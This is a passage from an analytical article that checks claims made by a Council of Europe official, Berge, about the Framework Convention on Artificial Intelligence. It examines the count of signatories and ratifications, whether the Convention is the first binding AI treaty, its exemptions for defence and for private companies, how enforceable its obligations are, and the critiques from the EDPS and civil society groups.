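He said that seventeen nations and the EU had signed, seven more signatories than in Warsaw, and that four of them were not members of the Council. At least five were not members. Israel and the United States had signed on the first day, according to the Council of Europe, and Canada, Japan and Uruguay signed later. His count of four matches the countries he had named in Seoul, where he left out Israel.

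In speeches in Warsaw, Strasbourg and London, Berge gave the number of signatures, but he did not say in any known speech how many states had ratified the treaty. In Warsaw he expected the five ratifications "very soon". Thirteen months later he told the London conference that he was "again" encouraging countries inside and outside Europe to sign and ratify. He made no known statement on the treaty in 2026. The EU ratified it that May at the foreign ministers' session in Chișinău, as CADE's *European Union ratifies Council of Europe AI convention* reports, about three and a half months before he left office.

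## Whether it is the first binding international treaty on AI

In London, Berge called the Convention "the first ever binding international treaty on Artificial Intelligence". This correctly describes the type of document, since no earlier treaty is known to be devoted to AI and this one creates legal duties for the states that join it. However, it was still not in force in early December 2026. Two of his other phrases are harder to defend, because the Convention's obligations are only partly "enforceable" and do not apply "across all aspects of life where AI is in use".

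### Earlier agreements on AI

Governments had agreed on several international texts about AI before May 2024, but nearly all were voluntary. UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. It covers much of the same ground as the Convention, including privacy, fairness and human oversight, but it is not legally binding. The resolution on safe and trustworthy AI that the United Nations General Assembly adopted in March 2024 is not binding either, because the Assembly's resolutions on policy are only recommendations.

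The EU's AI Act is binding and in many respects stricter than the Convention, but it is EU legislation. It applies directly to companies and authorities in the EU, and other countries cannot join it. EU ministers gave it final approval on 21 May 2024, four days after the Convention was adopted, but it took effect first, on 1 August 2024.

The treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) lists the AI texts that the negotiators took into account. Apart from the AI Act, all are declarations, resolutions, recommendations or voluntary codes. The list supports the claim that the treaty is the first of its kind, although it comes from the organisation that makes the claim.

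Trade agreements are the most likely counterexamples. The drafters allowed for them by letting states that already have a treaty on the same matters keep applying it, if they do so consistently with the Convention's purpose. In 2020 Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed a Digital Economy Partnership Agreement with an article committing them to try to promote ethical frameworks for AI. That agreement is binding and in force, but AI is one of its many subjects. Berge's claim therefore holds if a treaty "on" AI means one devoted to AI, which is the natural reading, but not if it means any treaty with a clause on AI.

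The narrower claim in the Council's press release of 17 May 2024 avoids this problem because it covers only treaties with the Convention's own purpose. The Council of Europe (2026) used almost the same sentence when Albania signed in June 2026. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, a page on the Council of Europe's website, more loosely calls the Convention "the world's first internationally binding legal text on the issue". That phrase could also describe the AI Act, which applies in 27 countries and took effect while the Convention was awaiting ratifications.

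### Whether it binds anyone yet

General treaty law requires signatories only to avoid defeating a treaty's purpose while they decide whether to ratify it. Article 30 of the Convention (Council of Europe, 2024) requires five ratifications, at least three of them from Council members, and then a three-month wait before the Convention enters into force.

The EU became the first to ratify, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Because the EU is not a member of the Council, its ratification counts towards the five required but not towards the three that must come from members. If Norway, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Japan all ratified on 15 December 2026, there would be five ratifications, three of them from members. The three-month waiting period would end on 15 March 2027, and the Convention would bind all five from 1 April. If the other four were instead Norway, Canada, Japan and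 the United States, only one of the five ratifications would come from a member, and the Convention would not enter into force.

On 23 October 2026, the entry for the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database showed 21 signatories, one ratification and no date of entry into force. To be in force by 1 December, the Convention needed a fifth ratification by the end of August, and later ratifications could not bring it into force before 1 January 2027.

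The signatories are fifteen Council members, five other states (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay) and the EU. None of the EU's 27 member states has signed in its own name. Under EU law, a treaty that the Union concludes also binds its members, so France and Germany will have duties under the Convention once it is in force. But the absence of the 27 delays its entry into force, because the EU's ratification does not count as theirs, even though they all belong to the Council of Europe. Unless some of them join separately, the three ratifications required from Council members must come from countries outside the EU.

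The United States signed the Convention on the first day, under President Biden, but has not ratified it. Berge often cited the American signature as a sign of the treaty's reach. The signature shows that the text was acceptable to the government of the country where most leading AI companies are based, but it does not oblige that government to apply the Convention to those companies.

Some published accounts get the treaty's status wrong. An August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) states that the Convention had "crossed the ratification threshold" and would take effect that November, and it names the United Kingdom, France and Norway among the countries that had ratified. No signatory had ratified it, and France had not even signed. *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*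 (European Interest, 2026) makes a smaller error, reporting that the European Parliament consented to the EU's "signature" by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. The EU had already signed in September 2024, and the vote cleared the way for it to ratify.

### What "all aspects of life" leaves out

The Convention exempts national defence entirely. The drafters took the wording of this exemption from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which excludes defence from the organisation's work. States may apply the Convention to national security but do not have to. Research and development on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Testing an unfinished system on members of the public could therefore bring it under the treaty.

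Whether the Convention covers facial recognition depends on who uses it and why. If the police use it to find a robbery suspect, the Convention applies, because it covers ordinary law enforcement. If an intelligence service uses the same software to look for foreign spies, the state can exempt that use. The Convention excludes an army's use of it for national defence, whatever the state prefers. The drafters pointed out that other human rights treaties may still apply in all three cases.

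How the Convention treats private companies affects far more people. When a company is not acting for a public authority, a state can either apply the Convention's principles and obligations to it or "address risks and impacts" through "other appropriate measures". The state must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change it later.

A private retailer might use software to rank job applicants. If the software was trained on records of the retailer's past hires, who were mostly men, it could mark women down. The drafters named recruitment among the uses of AI that could lead to human rights violations.

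Norway took the first option when it signed. Once the Convention binds it, Norway will need rules on equality, accountability and risk management that cover the retailer. These could be existing laws, since the Convention lets states "adopt or maintain" measures. They would have to provide for an assessment of the software's effects on people's rights, records and monitoring, and, where appropriate, testing before first use. If the software significantly affected human rights, a rejected applicant would need access to enough information to contest the decision, and an authority to complain to. She would normally rely on Norwegian law, because the Convention places its duties on states, not retailers.

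Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures". It would still have to address the risk of biased hiring, but not necessarily through legislation. According to the explanatory report, a state can use "administrative and voluntary measures". It might, for example, publish a code of practice for recruiters and otherwise rely on existing discrimination law. The woman could still sue under that law, and the state could not use the option to weaken its existing human rights obligations. But she might never find out that software had ranked her, and the Convention would not require the state to make the retailer tell her.

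The EU took the first option. In its declaration, it committed to apply the Convention's principles to private companies by implementing its AI Act, which classes recruitment software as high-risk. If a ministry used the retailer's software to hire civil servants, the Convention would apply in full in Norway, Ukraine and the EU.

The Dutch database lists declarations only from these three. The other eighteen signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, can wait until they ratify to make theirs, so it is not yet known how much of the private sector the treaty will cover in practice.

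### How far the obligations are enforceable

Most of the Convention's articles state what each party "shall" do, which is the language of legal duty, but the duties themselves are often quite weak. States must take measures "as appropriate" to promote the reliability of AI systems, and these "could include" requirements on quality and security. In Seoul, Berge had presented reliability as a technical idea that the Convention anchored in international law. The Convention does cover reliability, but a state would breach that article only if it did very little.

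The duty to tell people that they are dealing with a machine is also weaker than the Council's press release suggested. States must "seek to ensure" that people know this, "as appropriate for the context". The drafters expected the duty to cover a chatbot on a government website, but did not mean it to apply where the use of AI is obvious or where telling people would defeat the purpose, as in some police work.

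The section on remedies is firmer. States must ensure that information about AI systems with significant effects on human rights is documented and given to the authorities entitled to see it and, where appropriate, to the people affected. The information must be sufficient for someone to challenge a decision that an AI system made or "substantially informed". This addresses a weakness of ordinary complaint procedures, which are of little use to people who do not know why a computer turned them down. However, each state decides what counts as a significant effect or a substantially informed decision. If a recruiter said that an AI system's ranking of applicants was only one of many considerations, a state might conclude that this duty did not apply.

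The Convention's purpose is to make states apply to AI the human rights they already recognise. It creates no new rights, as its drafters said plainly. A person with a complaint will therefore usually rely on older laws, which the Convention makes easier to use.

The Convention also does not set up a court. If two states disagree about what it requires, they must seek a settlement through negotiation or another peaceful method of their choice. The Conference of the Parties, where the member governments will meet, can help them settle the dispute and can recommend how to interpret the text, but its recommendations are not binding. Each state must report to the Conference within two years of joining and periodically after that. Governments will mainly review one another under the AI Convention, whereas the Council's treaty on violence against women has an independent group of experts that evaluates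 each country.

National bodies handle daily supervision and must be independent, with the powers and resources they need. According to the explanatory report, however, this work could take place "within particular government bodies", as long as they are sufficiently distant from those they supervise. A country could get real enforcement by giving the job to a strong data protection authority or equality body, but where neither exists, a weak office inside a ministry might be the only place to complain, and other governments could do little beyond raising the matter at the Conference.

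The obligations are therefore about as enforceable as each state makes them. Governments cannot, however, attach reservations to the treaty, which states often use in other treaties to exempt themselves from particular articles. The only exception lets federal states adjust their obligations to fit the division of power between central and regional government.

### The critics and the drafters' replies

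Some of the sharpest criticism of the treaty came from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), an independent authority that monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. The EDPS supported a binding instrument and had helped negotiate the treaty as part of the EU's delegation. On 11 March 2024, three days before the negotiators approved the draft, it warned that the treaty could be a "missed opportunity" (EDPS, 2024).

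The EDPS's first objection was to the draft's "very high level of generality" and "largely declarative nature". It expected countries to apply such a text differently, which would undermine legal certainty and the level playing field the text was meant to create. Berge used legal certainty and a level playing field as arguments for the treaty.

The explanatory report defends the generality as deliberate. The drafters wanted principles that states could apply flexibly as the technology changed, and thought each state was best placed to choose rules that suited its own legal system. This is a good reason to avoid technical detail, which would have dated quickly, but it does not really answer the point about the level playing field. A company that operates in both Norway and Ukraine could face the Convention's full set of principles in one country and a voluntary code in the other, even though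 both countries complied with the treaty.

The EDPS also objected to limiting the treaty to public authorities and those acting for them. The final text does extend to other companies, but the compromise left many critics unhappy. The Council's own Parliamentary Assembly regretted that the treaty "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", according to *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, an article by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group. CAIDP called the difference a potentially significant loophole. Other civil society organisations, including AlgorithmWatch, had campaigned in early 2024 for equal treatment of the public and private sectors and against a blanket exemption for national security.

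The drafters replied that legal systems differ, that the duty to address private-sector risks is binding whatever measures a state uses, and that they expected states to develop their approaches over time. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a legal analysis from Lund University, Stoyanova connects the way the treaty covers public authorities and private companies to its negotiation within the Council of Europe. Those negotiations included governments with very different ideas about regulating business, and the British and Canadian negotiators in Riyadh later defended the text as one that many countries could join. They were probably right that fewer countries would have signed a stricter treaty. But the critics are right about the loophole, because a state can join without giving people any new protection against a private company's AI if its existing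 law and voluntary measures are adequate.

The last objection concerned "red lines", or uses of AI that the treaty itself would prohibit. The EDPS was "deeply concerned" that the draft had none, and that it gave states neither clear criteria nor examples to help them decide what to ban. It cited the Council's Oviedo Convention on biomedicine as a model, which has a protocol prohibiting human cloning.

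The final text still prohibits no uses of AI. Each state must assess whether a ban, moratorium or other measure is needed when it judges a use incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The drafters defended this by arguing that a ban is a grave step. They wanted a state to consider first whether it could reduce the risk in another way, and to be able to lift a ban if better safeguards became available.

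That argument is reasonable for uses whose dangers are uncertain, but less convincing for uses that most of the negotiating governments already opposed. The preamble condemns the use of AI for repression through unlawful surveillance and censorship, but no article specifically bans it. In the EU, the AI Act prohibits certain uses outright, including some kinds of social scoring. Elsewhere, a government that joins the Convention can decide that the same practices are compatible with human rights and allow them. Other human rights treaties might still forbid them, but someone would have to bring a case under those treaties.
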